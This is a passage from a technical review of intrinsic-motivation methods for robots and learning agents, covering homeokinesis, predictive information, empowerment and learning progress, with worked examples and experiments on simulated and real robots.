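In the main test, a simulated four-wheeled robot with a camera shared a circular corridor with five yellow balls. The goal was to have a ball large and central in the camera image, and the robot had to learn from scratch how its wheels affected that image. In 30-minute runs, moderate guidance raised the time with a ball in sight from 100 to 600 seconds and cut the average distance to the nearest ball from 5 to 2 robot lengths. The balls, which had barely moved without guidance, travelled the equivalent of about 100 laps. With $\gamma$ at 1, which switches homeokinesis off, the robot mostly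 got stuck against the walls, so the goal alone wasn't enough to teach it to drive.

The guided robot could also recover from drastic changes to its camera view. Martius and colleagues rotated the camera, then turned it to face backwards, then turned it upside down, and the controller received no information about the changes. Performance dropped after each change and recovered within about ten minutes, except with the backward view, which the robot's own body partly blocked. The researchers acknowledge that a hand-written program could also push balls, but it would steer the wrong way once the picture was upside down.

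A second method uses rewards. Martius and colleagues multiply the time-loop error by $1 - \tanh(r)$, where $r$ is the reward, so the higher the reward, the more slowly the controller learns. The robot is already behaving as desired when the reward arrives, and slower learning makes that behaviour last longer. They rewarded the sphere for spinning in 20 one-hour runs. Nearly all the rewarded spheres spun fast on average, whereas unrewarded ones rarely spun.

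Smith Bize used homeokinesis to prepare robots for ordinary reinforcement learning. Robots that first explored without a goal and learned a model from that experience then increased their reward faster and ended with a higher reward.

### Would the robot still choose the dark room?

The error $\xi^2/c^2$ falls when $c$ grows or $\xi$ shrinks. Since $\tanh$ keeps $c$ near 1.2, most of the possible reduction would come from a smaller $\xi$. Suppose the unpredicted part of the readings is typically 0.01 in an empty room and 0.1 in a room full of rolling balls. At equal sensitivity, the error is a hundred times larger among the balls. An agent that planned ahead to minimise its total time-loop error would go to the empty room and move around there.

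The robots in these experiments don't plan, and their learning rule treats $\xi$ as given. The rule accounts for how the weights affect sensitivity but not for how they affect the amount of noise the robot will meet, so it doesn't directly push the robot towards quiet places.

There is an indirect one, though. The size of each weight change is proportional to $\xi^2$, so a robot changes its behaviour quickly when its predictions are poor and slowly when they are good. Martius and colleagues say this is why predictable behaviours persist and why the unrewarded sphere tends not to spin. In their account, spinning is hard to predict at first, so the controller abandons it before the model has learned it. This makes it harder for the robot to learn new skills.

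The same mechanism should make robots linger in quiet places, and it also makes them slow to start moving there. With disturbances ten times smaller than in the earlier example, $c$ would take about 23,400 steps to pass 1 instead of 234. With no disturbance, it would never change. Martius and colleagues add noise to the simulated wheel sensors, partly for realism, and note that this also keeps the time-loop error from reaching zero. A real robot has enough noise of its own, but for a simulated robot with no disturbances, the designer would have to add some.

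The best evidence of how strong the pull is in practice comes from the corridor with the balls. When no ball was in view, the program set the camera's prediction errors to zero, so the robot could have reduced its error by keeping away from the balls. But without guidance, its distances to the nearest ball were spread almost evenly, so it neither sought the balls nor clearly avoided them. It had a ball in sight for only 100 of the 30 minutes' 1,800 seconds, but this could be chance, as there is no figure for a robot that drives at random.

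In other experiments, homeokinetic robots stayed active in rich surroundings. Der reports that his robots developed a much greater variety of movements with other robots around than in static surroundings, and that two humanoids in a narrow arena grappled like wrestlers. But the arena made contact almost unavoidable, so neither robot was seeking out the other. Der also saw a humanoid's repertoire shrink somewhat after 10 to 20 hours. Its controller included a second network meant to stabilise recurring movements, which may well explain this.

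Homeokinesis explores movements much more convincingly than places. Smith Bize tested it on a simulated pendulum whose motor was too weak to lift the weight directly. The pendulum learned to swing back and forth, gathered momentum and made full turns. In time it visited every angle, including those near the unstable upright position, and it needed nothing interesting nearby to do so. A homeokinetic robot in a dark room would likewise try out what its body can do, but nothing in the objective would lead it to look for the door.

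### Simpler rules and the return of rest

Der and Martius then looked for rules that avoid the troublesome inverse of $L$. In *Information driven self-organization of complex robotic behaviors* (2013), Martius, Der and Ay replaced the time-loop error with predictive information, which is high when readings are varied but still predictable. Their rule does not invert $L$, and it also produced a hysteresis cycle that the robot starts by itself. Der and Martius (2017) point out in *Self-Organized Behavior Generation for Musculoskeletal Robots* that this rule still has to invert a matrix describing the noise.

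Their next rule, differential extrinsic plasticity, has no need for either. It begins from the idea that a robot's movements should agree with the world's response to them. Let $\dot{x}$ be the present rate of change of the readings and $\dot{x}'$ the rate a moment later. A simple mapping $M$ translates $\dot{x}'$ back into the motor change that would have caused it. In *Dynamical self-consistency leads to behavioral development and emergent social interactions in robots*, they give the rule as

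$$\tau\,\Delta C = M\,\dot{x}'\,\dot{x}^{\top} - C.$$

If a change in one reading regularly comes just before a change in another, the first term strengthens the connection between them. The second term makes old connections fade over a time $\tau$. The controller then rescales each motor's weights to a fixed overall strength $\kappa$. In the 2017 experiments, the controller also divided the first term by the squared size of $\dot{x}$, which reduced pauses in the movement.

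They tested the rule on a real arm with a human-like shoulder and elbow. Nine motors wound up tendons attached to springs, and each reading combined a tendon's length with the compression of its spring. Such arms are hard to control because pulling one tendon changes the tension in all the others, and the shoulder can dislocate if a tendon goes slack. All the weights started at zero, $\tau$ was one second, and the controller had no information about what was attached to the arm.

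When a bottle was hung from the arm on a string, the arm was nearly still at first, apart from occasional bursts of movement. The swinging bottle tugged faintly on the springs, the rule amplified this pattern, and within about 40 seconds the arm was driving the bottle in a steady circle. When the experimenters shortened the string, the motion broke down at once. With a half-filled bottle fixed to it, the arm came to shake the bottle roughly along its axis, whether the bottle was horizontal or vertical. Only the water hitting the inside of the bottle indicated that direction. The shoulder did not dislocate in any of the experiments.

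The arm responds more directly to its surroundings than the earlier robots did, because the rule strengthens movements that produce a response the arm can sense. But rest is again a solution. Der and Martius observe that anyone can stop the arm by holding it, because the motors settle once the sensor readings stop changing. In the handshake experiment, they brought the arm to rest and it stayed there until somebody nudged it. The error they derive for the rule is the squared gap between $M\dot{x}'$ and the actual rate of change of the motor commands, and this error is zero when nothing moves. To keep the arm active, they set $\kappa$ by hand to a value large enough for spontaneous movement.

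## Predictive information and empowerment: rewarding variety and predictability together

Homeokinesis gets robots moving by making rest unstable, but rest can still score well on its objective. Predictive information changes the score itself. In its full form, it is the mutual information between everything an agent has sensed so far and everything it will sense from now on. For most robots nobody can calculate that, so researchers usually compare each reading only with the one before it:

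$$I(S_t; S_{t-1}) = H(S_t) - H(S_t \mid S_{t-1})$$

The first term rewards varied readings, and the second penalises variation that the previous reading doesn't help predict. If a robot rests in a static place, both terms are zero. If it sits in pure noise, its readings vary a lot, but none helps predict the next, so the two terms cancel. Mutual information can't be negative, so rest and noise both get the lowest possible score, whereas rest gets the best possible score when the robot is rewarded for minimising prediction error.

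This is why only the workshop scored above zero in the three-room example, with 2 bits. A little noise in the workshop doesn't change the ranking, because the room still scores about 1.8 bits if one reading in a hundred is wrong.

However, the formula contains no actions, so a motionless robot facing a light that steps through four colours in a fixed order would also score 2 bits.

### A measure for a robot that keeps changing

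Entropy depends on probabilities, and estimating them takes a long record of the same kind of behaviour, which a robot that keeps changing its behaviour doesn't produce. In *Information driven self-organization of complex robotic behaviors*, Martius, Der and Ay therefore looked only at a short window, taking the reading from $\tau$ steps ago as given and considering how far the readings could have spread since then. They called the result time-local predictive information.

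To calculate it, they ran the forward model from the start of the window without any noise and subtracted its forecast from the actual readings. If the prediction errors are small and follow a bell curve, the measure is

$$I^{\tau} = \tfrac{1}{2} \ln|\Sigma| - \tfrac{1}{2} \ln|D|$$

Here $D$ is the covariance matrix of the one-step prediction errors, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the deviations that have built up since the window began. The determinant, written with vertical bars, gives the spread. The measure is therefore high when small errors grow into large deviations.

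Over a single step the two matrices are equal and the measure is zero, so the shortest useful window is two steps. Martius, Der and Ay used this window in their robot experiments. With $L$ again standing for the effect of the present readings on the next ones, $\Sigma$ is then $D + LDL^{\top}$. For a robot with one sensor, the noise cancels out completely:

$$I^{\tau} = \tfrac{1}{2} \ln(1 + L^2)$$

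In bits, this is 0 when $L$ is 0, 0.5 when $L$ is 1, and about 1.2 when $L$ is 2. Like the time-loop error, it favours a sensitive robot, but the size of the disturbances no longer matters. A one-sensor robot's feedback grows equally fast in quiet and noisy rooms, unlike under homeokinesis, and the robot then needs only the faintest disturbance to set it off.

With the short window, however, rest can score higher than movement. In the robot whose speed follows a $\tanh$ curve, $L$ is largest at rest. With a feedback strength of 1.19, the time-local measure used on robots is about 0.64 bits at rest and 0.28 bits at the stable driving speed, whereas the original measure gives rest the lowest possible score. As with the time-loop error, the robot moves because rest is unstable.

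### The learning rule

The controller multiplies the readings $x$ by a matrix of weights $C$, adds a bias $h$ and applies $\tanh$ to get the motor commands $y$. To raise the time-local measure, Martius, Der and Ay changed the weights and biases by

$$\Delta C_{ij} = \varepsilon\,(\delta\mu_i\,\delta x_j - \gamma_i\,y_i\,x_j), \qquad \Delta h_i = -\varepsilon\,\gamma_i\,y_i$$

In the first term, $\delta x_j$ is the deviation at sensor $j$ one step earlier, and $\delta\mu_i$ is the latest deviation, traced back through the forward model to motor $i$. If a deviation at a sensor regularly comes just before one that the motor could have helped to produce, the connection between them gets stronger, and small disturbances grow. The second term weakens connections to motors that are already near their limits, where $\tanh$ is almost flat and a motor barely responds to a change in its input. The factor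 $\gamma_i$ is usually positive, so the bias usually moves in the opposite direction to the current command.

Martius, Der and Ay derived this rule by leaving out the term $\ln|D|$, which penalises unpredictable behaviour, on the grounds that the prediction errors are mostly noise that the controller can't influence. The rule therefore pushes the robot to amplify disturbances and never pushes it directly towards behaviour it can predict. They defend the omission by pointing out that controllers this simple typically produce predictable movements anyway. This is plausible for a controller with one layer of neurons, but it means that much of the predictability comes from the controller's design.

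They also replaced the averages in the formula with the latest single measurement and often used a high learning rate, so the rule only roughly follows the formula. They saw this as an advantage because the robot never settles into a final behaviour, and they preferred to call the process "exploration dynamics" rather than "learning".

In the one-speed robot, the rule matches homeokinesis except for the pace of learning, so the robot again drives back and forth. The new theory attributes the switching to the length of the window. The two directions are like neighbouring valleys, and the robot's speed is like a ball in one of them. Over a very long window, noise carries the ball into both valleys, and the measure is highest when they are equally deep, so the bias would settle at zero. Over two steps, the ball stays in one valley. The rule makes that valley shallower until the ball rolls into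 the other, where the process starts again. The alternation continues even when the equations contain no noise.

### Eighteen joints with separate controllers

An earlier experiment with a chain of coupled wheeled robots had given the researchers some encouragement. The predictive information of one wheel's sensor was highest when the robots cooperated well enough for the whole chain to move around. A measure taken at one wheel could therefore reflect the behaviour of the whole chain.

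They then tried the time-local rule on a simulated ring with twelve hinges and six sliding joints. Each joint had its own one-neuron controller, which received only that joint's position. The motors were made too weak to hold the ring round, because a round ring would roll at the slightest push. With fixed weights and no bias, the ring didn't travel far at any setting.

When the biases could change and the learning rate was above a threshold, the ring began to roll. Martius, Der and Ay measured how far it travelled in ten simulated minutes, with ten runs at each learning rate, and found that it rolled at a wide range of rates. When the ring met an obstacle, it climbed over it or turned back. The controllers were connected only through the body, so the pull of each joint on its neighbours must have coordinated them.

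The ring stopped when the researchers switched learning off and started rolling again when they switched it back on. Its rolling depended on the biases continuing to change, whereas an ordinary robot that has learned to walk can stop learning and keep walking.

The humanoid in the next experiment had 17 joints under a single controller, which sensed only the joint angles. Martius, Der and Ay put it on flat ground, on an elastic rope, on a high bar and in a narrow pit. They ran each setting for 40 simulated minutes from three slightly different starting poses, always with the same initial weights. When they grouped the twelve runs by how similar the controllers' weights were, runs from the same setting fell into the same group, so the surroundings had shaped the controller although it had no sensor for them. The pit produced the most distinctive weights. The weights from the ground and the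 rope were fairly similar, even though the movements looked quite different.

They also counted how many independent patterns of joint movement accounted for 95% of the variation in the joint angles. The count rose as they looked at longer stretches of time. This suggests that the humanoid made one fairly simple, coordinated movement at a time and kept switching from one movement to another. A high count alone would mean little, because random motor commands produce the highest count.

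The count was also higher than with learning switched off, so the researchers concluded that their rule produces more complex behaviour than any fixed controller. The comparison doesn't establish this, since a different fixed controller might have done better.

### Adding the measure to a task

If maximising predictive information leads a robot to discover regular movements, it should also help the robot learn a task. *Linear combination of one-step predictive information with an external reward* tests this in the simplest way, by adding predictive information to the reward for the task. Zahedi, Martius and Ay used a learning method that makes small random changes to the whole controller, runs it for an episode, and keeps more of the changes that raise the total reward. They calculated predictive information from the record of each episode.

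Their first task was to swing a pole upright on a moving cart and balance it there. The task reward was zero unless the pole was within 5 degrees of upright. They chose this task because balancing conflicts with the added reward, since a balanced pole hardly moves and its angle therefore has little entropy. In 100 runs per setting, a small bonus sped up learning at first. After about 4,000 of the 10,000 updates, the runs without a bonus overtook those with the largest bonus, which was 5% of the maximum task reward. The runs with the smallest bonus, 1.25%, stayed slightly ahead, but the differences were not statistically significant.

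In the second task, a simulated six-legged robot had to walk as far as possible on flat ground. The bonus made no noticeable difference. The researchers had deliberately made this task easy, with a proven type of controller that used the same 32 parameters for every leg, and the robot learned to walk within a few updates without the bonus.

The bonus helped most in the third task, in which another six-legged robot had to climb out of a walled arena and got no task reward until it was outside. A bonus of 1% greatly reduced the average number of updates the robot needed before it reliably escaped:

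| Wall height | Updates without a bonus | Updates with a 1% bonus |
|---|---|---|
| No wall | 500 | 250 |
| 0.1 m | 1,100 | 350 |
| 0.2 m | 5,000 | 1,000 |

But by the end of training, robots with the bonus did no better than those without it, and some did worse. Zahedi, Martius and Ay concluded that adding the two rewards in this way is not generally advisable.

They also tried rewarding entropy alone, with no penalty for unpredictability. This worked about as well as predictive information in the arena and better on the cart. The robots evidently had to keep moving until they came across the task reward, and rewarding any variety in their readings was enough to make them do so. The penalty for unpredictability, which distinguishes predictive information from a plain reward for variety, brought no measurable benefit in these tests.

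Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay (2016), in *Information Theoretically Aided Reinforcement Learning for Embodied Agents*, reached a much more favourable result. Their simulated robot, Svenja, resembled an ant. It had six legs and 24 controllable degrees of freedom, and the three legs on each side differed in length, weight and strength. The task was to move forwards quickly. Instead of adding the rewards, they multiplied them:

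$$r = v^{\,w} \, m^{\,1-w}$$

Here $v$ is the forward speed, $m$ is the average predictive information of the individual sensors, and $w$ sets the balance between them. The score used in practice was the square of this product with the sign of the speed kept, so that walking backwards gave a negative score.

They ran 30 robots at each of five settings, for about 30,000 updates each. Setting $w$ to 0.75, which gave predictive information a weight of 25%, produced the highest mean, median and maximum speed. With speed as the only reward, some robots soon learned to walk well, but more than half made no significant progress. Robots rewarded only for predictive information did not become fast walkers.

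Multiplication may explain part of the difference between the two studies. With a sum, a robot can collect the bonus while ignoring the task, but with a product it gets nothing unless it also moves forwards. This can't be the whole explanation, because Montúfar and colleagues also tried a weighted sum and got similar results.

The difficulty of the task probably matters more. Without the bonus, Svenja often got stuck, and the robot behind the high wall was stuck for a long time. The bonus got both of them learning, but the flat-ground walker didn't need it. The bonus also suits some tasks better than others. Walking requires regular movements of the joints, while balancing a pole requires the opposite. Across all of Svenja's runs, the correlation between speed and predictive information was 0.79.

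The finding that the bonus lowers final performance may also depend on difficulty. The arena robots eventually learned to escape without a bonus, so any harm from adding one could be seen. Most of Svenja's runs without a bonus were still stuck when training stopped, so even a bonus that did some harm would look good in comparison. The learning methods also differed. Montúfar and colleagues adjusted the controller from rewards at each time step, and neither group tried the other's method on its own robot. Both groups suggest reducing the bonus as training goes on, which would keep the early benefit and avoid the later loss in performance.

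### Counting what an agent could do

Empowerment builds the agent's actions into the measure. Belikov, who takes the definition from work by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv in 2005, writes the empowerment of a state $s$ as

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a \mid s)} I(A; S' \mid s)$$

where $A$ is the action and $S'$ is the state that follows. The maximum is over all the ways in which the agent could choose its actions, so empowerment describes a situation and not the agent's current habits.

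For example, an agent in the middle of a grid can move to any of four neighbouring squares and has an empowerment of 2 bits. In a corner, two of the four moves leave it where it is, so it has three possible outcomes and an empowerment of about 1.6 bits.

If the workshop agent stops repeating its routine and picks each of the four actions at random, its readings still vary, but one reading no longer helps to predict the next. Its predictive information therefore falls to 0, but its empowerment stays at 2 bits because each action still determines the reading that follows.

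| Situation | Predictive information (bits) | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Dark room | 0 | 0 |
| Static room | 0 | 0 |
| Workshop, actions in a fixed order | 2 | 2 |
| Workshop, random actions | 0 | 2 |
| Watching a light with four colours in a fixed order | 2 | 0 |

Empowerment also handles the noisy-television problem. Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* that white noise on a screen adds nothing to an agent's empowerment unless the agent can control the pixels.

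But because empowerment counts possible actions, an agent can have the full 2 bits while standing in the workshop and touching nothing. The do-nothing solution returns, though only in places where the agent could do a lot. Some learning methods avoid this by rewarding the agent for the actions it actually takes. One that Belikov describes trains a second model to guess the action from the states before and after it. The reward is

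$$r = \log q(a \mid s, s') - \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

where $q$ is the probability that the model gives to the action and $\pi$ is the probability with which the agent chose it. The reward is high when the action was hard to foresee but easy to identify afterwards.

An agent rewarded in this way will act, but often at random. If it can repaint the pixels of a picture, it may change many of them and produce something close to visual noise, which has no structure even though the agent controls it completely.

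### Balancing a pendulum without a reward for balance

Tiomkin and colleagues used empowerment to control a pendulum that started hanging straight down. It had a mass of 1 kg and a length of 1 m, and its motor could apply at most 1 newton metre of torque. Holding it horizontal would take almost ten times as much, so the controller could raise it only by swinging it back and forth.

Calculating empowerment exactly would mean comparing every possible sequence of actions. Tiomkin and colleagues simplified this by assuming that the actions and disturbances are small. They first worked out how the pendulum would move on its own, and then how much a small push at each moment would change where it ended up half a second after the start. This turns the pendulum into a type of communication channel whose capacity engineers already know how to calculate:

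$$\mathcal{E}(s) \approx \max_{\sum_i p_i = P} \; \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i \ln\bigl(1 + \rho_i(s)\, p_i\bigr)$$

Each $\rho_i(s)$ measures how strongly one pattern of pushes affects the outcome, and $p_i$ is the share of a fixed total power $P$ given to that pattern. The formula resembles the time-local measure for one sensor, $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1+L^2)$, because both reward sensitivity. However, $L$ includes the controller's own reactions, whereas $\rho_i$ includes only the effect of its actions on the world.

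At each step, the controller calculated the empowerment of the state that each possible torque would lead to, and applied the one with the highest value. It had the pendulum's equations of motion but no reward for being upright. Using the maximum torque, it swung the pendulum to the top in about 13 seconds, then held it there with very small torques.

The pendulum's empowerment is highest at the top because a small push has more effect there. Gravity carries the pendulum further in the direction of the push near the top, but pulls it back near the bottom. According to the equations of motion, a small push at the top changes the angle half a second later by about 2.3 times as much as the same push at the bottom.

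The same method balanced a pole on a cart and a double pendulum, which ended with both links upright even though its only motor was at the joint between them. The double pendulum is the more impressive case, because its motion can be chaotic and the motor can't push it in every direction.

These results contrast with the cart-pole test by Zahedi, Martius and Ay, where predictive information conflicted with balance because a balanced pole hardly moves. Empowerment favours balance because a balanced pole could easily move either way. But it suits this task only because the pole happens to be most sensitive when upright. It would work against a task such as keeping a crane's load hanging still.

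Tiomkin and colleagues acknowledge that their method takes an agent only to a few special points and that choosing actions one step at a time is unlikely to work for a humanoid robot. They recommend combining the method with specific goals and a learned model of the world.

### An agent that never leaves its toy

Neither measure requires an agent to see much of the world. Belikov gives the example of an agent "camping on a toy". It becomes obsessed with a switch that has many settings, because the switch is easy to control and responds at once.

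The attraction can be strong. An agent that can turn a dial to any of 1,024 positions has up to 10 bits of empowerment at each step, five times as much as in the workshop. It can also get 10 bits of predictive information by running through the positions in a fixed order. The sequence is varied and perfectly predictable, but it all comes from one small corner of the room, and the agent has no reason to visit the rest.

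Belikov describes similar traps that need no dial. An agent with a notebook can write random symbols in it and collect a reward because the page records its actions. Two agents can send each other arbitrary messages and reply predictably, so both get a high reward for controlling what the other sends back, although they have communicated nothing useful.

### The cost of counting and the choice of sensors

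Both measures are also hard to calculate. Zahedi, Martius and Ay note that the computation needed for predictive information grows exponentially with the number of sensors. If twelve joint sensors each have eight possible values, there are about 69 billion combinations, and a robot will never visit most of them. Zahedi and colleagues therefore calculated it for 20 randomly chosen pairs of sensors and added up the results. Montúfar and colleagues simplified the calculation further in their main experiment by treating each sensor separately. This needs far less data, but it can't detect whether the legs work together, so six legs that each swing regularly score well even if they push against each other.

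The computation needed to calculate empowerment grows exponentially with the number of steps the agent looks ahead. With four actions available at each step, ten steps already give more than a million sequences. Tiomkin and colleagues' approximation avoids this growth, but it relies on actions and disturbances being small. Belikov's method of guessing the action also takes less computation, but it gives only a lower bound on empowerment.

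When actions are continuous, an agent's empowerment can be infinite if the world has no noise and the agent can sense the result with perfect precision. The agent can also raise its score by making larger movements. Designers therefore have to limit the range of actions and add noise, and both choices affect which states score best.

Empowerment can depend on the number of steps considered, even in a tiny world. Belikov describes one in which an agent makes two choices, each 0 or 1. After the first choice it sees nothing new, and after the second it sees whether the two choices differed. If it chooses at random, neither choice alone gives any information about the result, so each appears to have no effect. Together they determine the result, so the agent's two-step empowerment is 1 bit, but an agent that added up the effects of its actions one at a time would find nothing worth doing.

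The choice of sensors has just as much influence. The humanoid's measure used only joint angles, so crossing the room could score as well as waving its limbs on the spot. Adding a position sensor would favour travel. Neither predictive information nor empowerment requires a task, but the choice of sensors can partly specify one.

### Hunger as a reason to leave

Belikov doubts that a better reward can solve the camping problem, because it seems to affect every information-based reward. People who love computer games eventually stop playing because they run out of resources such as energy, and Belikov proposes that artificial agents should also have resources that run out.

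In the proposed environment, each agent has an energy level $e$. Every action uses some energy and food restores it. The action that reaches the world is

$$a_{\text{effective}} = m(e)\,a + \sigma(e)\,\epsilon$$

where $a$ is the intended action and $\epsilon$ is random noise. As the energy runs down, $m$ shrinks and $\sigma$ grows, so the agent becomes weaker and clumsier. There is no reward for eating. A hungry agent simply has less control over what happens next, so an agent that values future empowerment should learn to find food.

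The effect could be large. Belikov suggests setting $m$ equal to the energy level and $\sigma$ to minus its natural logarithm, with limits on both. For a single normally distributed action with a standard deviation of 1, the information that gets through falls from about 3.1 bits at 90% energy to 0.3 bits at 50%. The agent would then have good reason to leave its toy well before it ran out of energy, but only if it looked far enough ahead, because the next turn of the dial uses very little.

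The second part of the proposal is to add opponents. Predators and prey that keep changing their behaviour make each other's surroundings harder to control, and competitors may take over a favourite toy. But Belikov thinks this could fail if opponents become predictable, or if agents divide up the territory so that each keeps its own toy. Scarce energy has a similar weakness, since an agent with a dial next to its food supply could alternate between the two indefinitely.

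Belikov plans to test agents in worlds that contain a controllable toy, a noisy television or prey that tries to escape, and to measure how long they spend on toys and how much of the space they cover. One comparison would stop energy from affecting the agents' actions, to check whether they chase prey because they need food or only because prey is interesting to follow. The paper reports no results from these experiments.

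## Rewarding improvement in prediction

Predictive information gives the workshop agent 2 bits at every step, long after it has learned its routine, and empowerment does the same for an agent with a dial. Learning progress instead rewards the agent only while its predictions improve. The reward is the recent fall in prediction error, so an error that stays the same brings no reward, whether it is high or low.

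Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues (2004), in *The Playground Experiment*, calculate it from a list of past errors. They take the average of the latest $n$ errors and subtract it from the same average $\tau$ steps earlier:

$$LP(t) = \bar{E}(t-\tau) - \bar{E}(t)$$

In an invented example, $n$ and $\tau$ are both 3, and a robot has tried each of three activities six times.

| Activity | Earlier errors | Latest errors | Fall in the average |
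|---|---|---|---|
| Facing a blank wall | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Watching a noisy screen | 9, 12, 10 | 11, 9, 10 | 0.3 |
| Pushing a ball | 10, 9, 8 | 6, 5, 4 | 4 |

A robot that minimised its error would face the wall, and one that maximised it would watch the screen. Learning progress favours the ball.

### From compression to robots

Schmidhuber, who had proposed rewarding prediction error in 1991, also worked on rewarding reductions in that error. Oudeyer and colleagues describe an early version in a grid world, where the agent compared its prediction error for a situation just before and just after experiencing that situation. The agent learned much faster than it otherwise would have, even when parts of the grid were pure noise.

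He later restated the idea in terms of data compression. A model that predicts well lets an agent store its observations in fewer bits, because the ideal code length for an observation equals its surprise. Suppose an agent has stored 1,000 readings at 3 bits each and then discovers a rule that generates all of them. If the rule takes 100 bits to write down, the record shrinks from 3,000 bits to 100, and the reward is the 2,900 bits saved. Schmidhuber (2007), in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity*, calls an unusually large saving a discovery. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, applies the principle to machines, infants, mathematicians and comedians. On this account, regular data is beautiful, but it interests an observer only while they are still finding the regularity.

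Frédéric Kaplan and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, at Sony's laboratory in Paris, applied learning progress to robots. In *Motivational principles for visual know-how development*, they had an AIBO, Sony's robot dog, develop visual skills from internal motivations alone. That robot had only one kind of activity, and the method can fail when there are several. Oudeyer and colleagues give the example of a robot in front of a television that shows only "snow". The robot's prediction error is high while its eyes are open and drops to zero when it closes them, which looks like rapid progress although the robot has learned nothing. They conclude that it would get stuck opening and closing its eyes.

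The rise in error when the robot opens its eyes cancels the gain from closing them, so the robot gets stuck only if it gives losses less weight than gains. But the signal is misleading either way, because error also falls when the robot switches from a hard activity to an easy one, even if it has learned nothing.

### Comparing like with like

The remedy was to compare each error only with earlier errors from similar situations. The last time the robot closed its eyes, its error was also zero, so closing them again brings no progress.

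The robot has to work out for itself which situations are similar. Its program, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, starts with a single region covering every combination of sensor readings and actions. When a region has collected more than a set number of experiences (50 in the 2004 version), the program splits it along one sensor or action variable. It chooses the split that makes the outcomes within each part as similar as possible.

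Each region has its own list of errors and its own forward model, which finds the most similar stored experience and predicts the same outcome. To choose an action, the robot samples some candidates and picks the one whose region has recently shown the most progress. It sometimes acts at random so that neglected regions still receive new data.

Oudeyer and colleagues first tried this on a simulated wheeled robot that had to predict its distance from a toy. The toy responded to the pitch of the robot's sounds. One range of pitches made it move at random, another made it jump to the robot, and a third made it stop, so the distance then depended on how the robot drove. After about 250 steps of trying everything, the robot concentrated on making the toy jump, which was the easiest to predict. It then moved on to making the toy stop, and rarely used the pitches that led to random movement.

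Over 100 runs, the curious robot learned the stopped-toy case about 2.6 times as fast as a robot that chose its actions at random. The random robot was ahead at first because the curious robot spent its early steps on the easy case.

### A robot dog on a play mat

In the main experiment, an AIBO sat on a baby's play mat with one toy it could bite and another it could bash. It couldn't walk, but it could turn its head, crouch and bite in the direction it was looking, or swing a leg. Five numbers specified an action: two for the direction of the head, one for the depth of the crouch, and two for the strength and angle of the swing.

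The robot had three binary sensors, which registered whether a toy was in view, whether something was in its mouth, and whether something was swinging in front of it. The robot had to predict each sensor's next value from the present values of all three and its chosen action. Most actions had no effect on the last two sensors, because the robot had to aim the right movement at the right toy to affect them.

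In the run that Oudeyer and colleagues describe in detail, the robot began by acting at random and hardly ever bit or bashed a toy. For a period it just looked around, then it bit in all directions, and then it bashed without looking anywhere in particular. Next, it moved its gaze around one of the toys, so that the toy kept going in and out of view. It then concentrated on biting the toy it could bite, and finally on bashing the other one while facing it.

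A single run took nearly a day, so the researchers trained a model of the play mat on several thousand recorded actions and ran the program 200 times in simulation. Every simulated run included a period of repeated successful biting, and 78% included a period of repeated successful bashing. In 34% of runs, the program followed the full sequence, looking first and then trying each movement without the right toy before trying it with the right one.

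The robot evidently found out for itself what each toy was good for. But the designers had supplied biting and bashing as ready-made movements, and this probably influenced the order in which the robot took up its actions. It usually started with looking, which requires it to set two numbers, then moved on to biting, which requires three, and bashing, which requires four. The toys also came to rest before each new action, so the robot never had to plan more than one step ahead.

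### The reward runs out

A robot rewarded for improving its predictions won't stay in a dark room for long, because its error there falls to zero almost at once and then can't fall any further. In the three-room example, an agent penalised for surprise stays out of the workshop because of its 12 bits of surprise. Those same bits attract an agent rewarded for progress because it can remove them by learning, whereas it can make no progress in the static room.

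But the agent can collect the 12 bits only once. Oudeyer and colleagues call a situation that currently offers the most progress a "progress niche", and note that these niches disappear as the robot learns to predict them. Under the formula, the rewards from an activity add up over time to $\tau$ times its total fall in error, because every average in between is added once and subtracted once. If the error starts at 10 and $\tau$ is 3, the robot can never earn more than 30 from that activity.

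Once the agent has learned everything it can, it earns no reward in any of the three rooms. Resting is then as good as any other behaviour, and even a tiny penalty for movement makes resting the best choice. Rewarding improvement therefore delays the do-nothing solution until the end of learning, whereas a simple reward for predictability allows it from the start.

Belikov warns that an agent can exhaust or exploit any fixed intrinsic objective. To keep producing new behaviour, the agent also needs a growing supply of challenges, such as new environments generated by a program.

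### Measuring progress reliably

Learning progress is the difference between two noisy averages. Suppose the errors in an unlearnable activity have a standard deviation of 5. With two separate windows of 25 errors each, the measured progress has a standard deviation of about 1.4. If a robot picks whichever of 20 such activities shows the most progress, the measured progress of its choice will average about 2.6, even though it can't learn any of them. Longer windows reduce the noise, but the robot then takes longer to respond when progress starts or stops.

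Schillaci, Ciria and Lara (2020), in *Tracking Emotions*, argue that the window should vary in size. In their simulated robot, which learns to point a camera at visual goals, the size depends on whether the forward model's overall error is rising or falling. They reason that large errors call for careful monitoring, while an agent that is doing well can save the effort. The complete system, which also adjusts how much the robot explores, did better than versions with fixed goals and fixed exploration.

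Choosing regions involves a similar compromise. A region that is too large mixes different activities, so the eye-closing problem returns inside it. If regions are too small, each one receives few experiences and the estimates become noisier. In the toy experiment, the program made its first cut at a pitch of 0.35, close to a true boundary at 0.34. But that robot had only one sensor and three action settings, and cutting up the space of camera images one pixel at a time would be much less useful.

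Newer methods avoid regions by keeping two copies of one neural network. In γ-progress, the current model learns from each new batch of experience, and an older copy follows it slowly. Keller, Tornell and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Behavior and Whole-Brain Dynamics Emerge in Embodied Zebrafish Agents*, write the reward as the difference in surprise between the two:

$$r_t = \log q_{\text{new}}(x_{t+1}) - \log q_{\text{old}}(x_{t+1})$$

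Both copies predict the same observation, so the robot gains nothing by switching from a hard activity to an easy one. If the observation is pure noise, both copies predict it about equally badly, so the reward is close to zero.

A single network has a different weakness, because training it on one activity can erase what it learned about another. Suppose the error for pushing a ball falls from 10 to 2, climbs back to 10 while the robot practises something else, and falls again when the robot returns to the ball. The second fall looks like new progress, so the robot could alternate between two activities indefinitely, relearning each one every time. With a list of errors, the jump from 2 to 10 at least counts as a loss when the robot returns, but comparing two copies of a network may show no loss, because both may have forgotten the activity by then.

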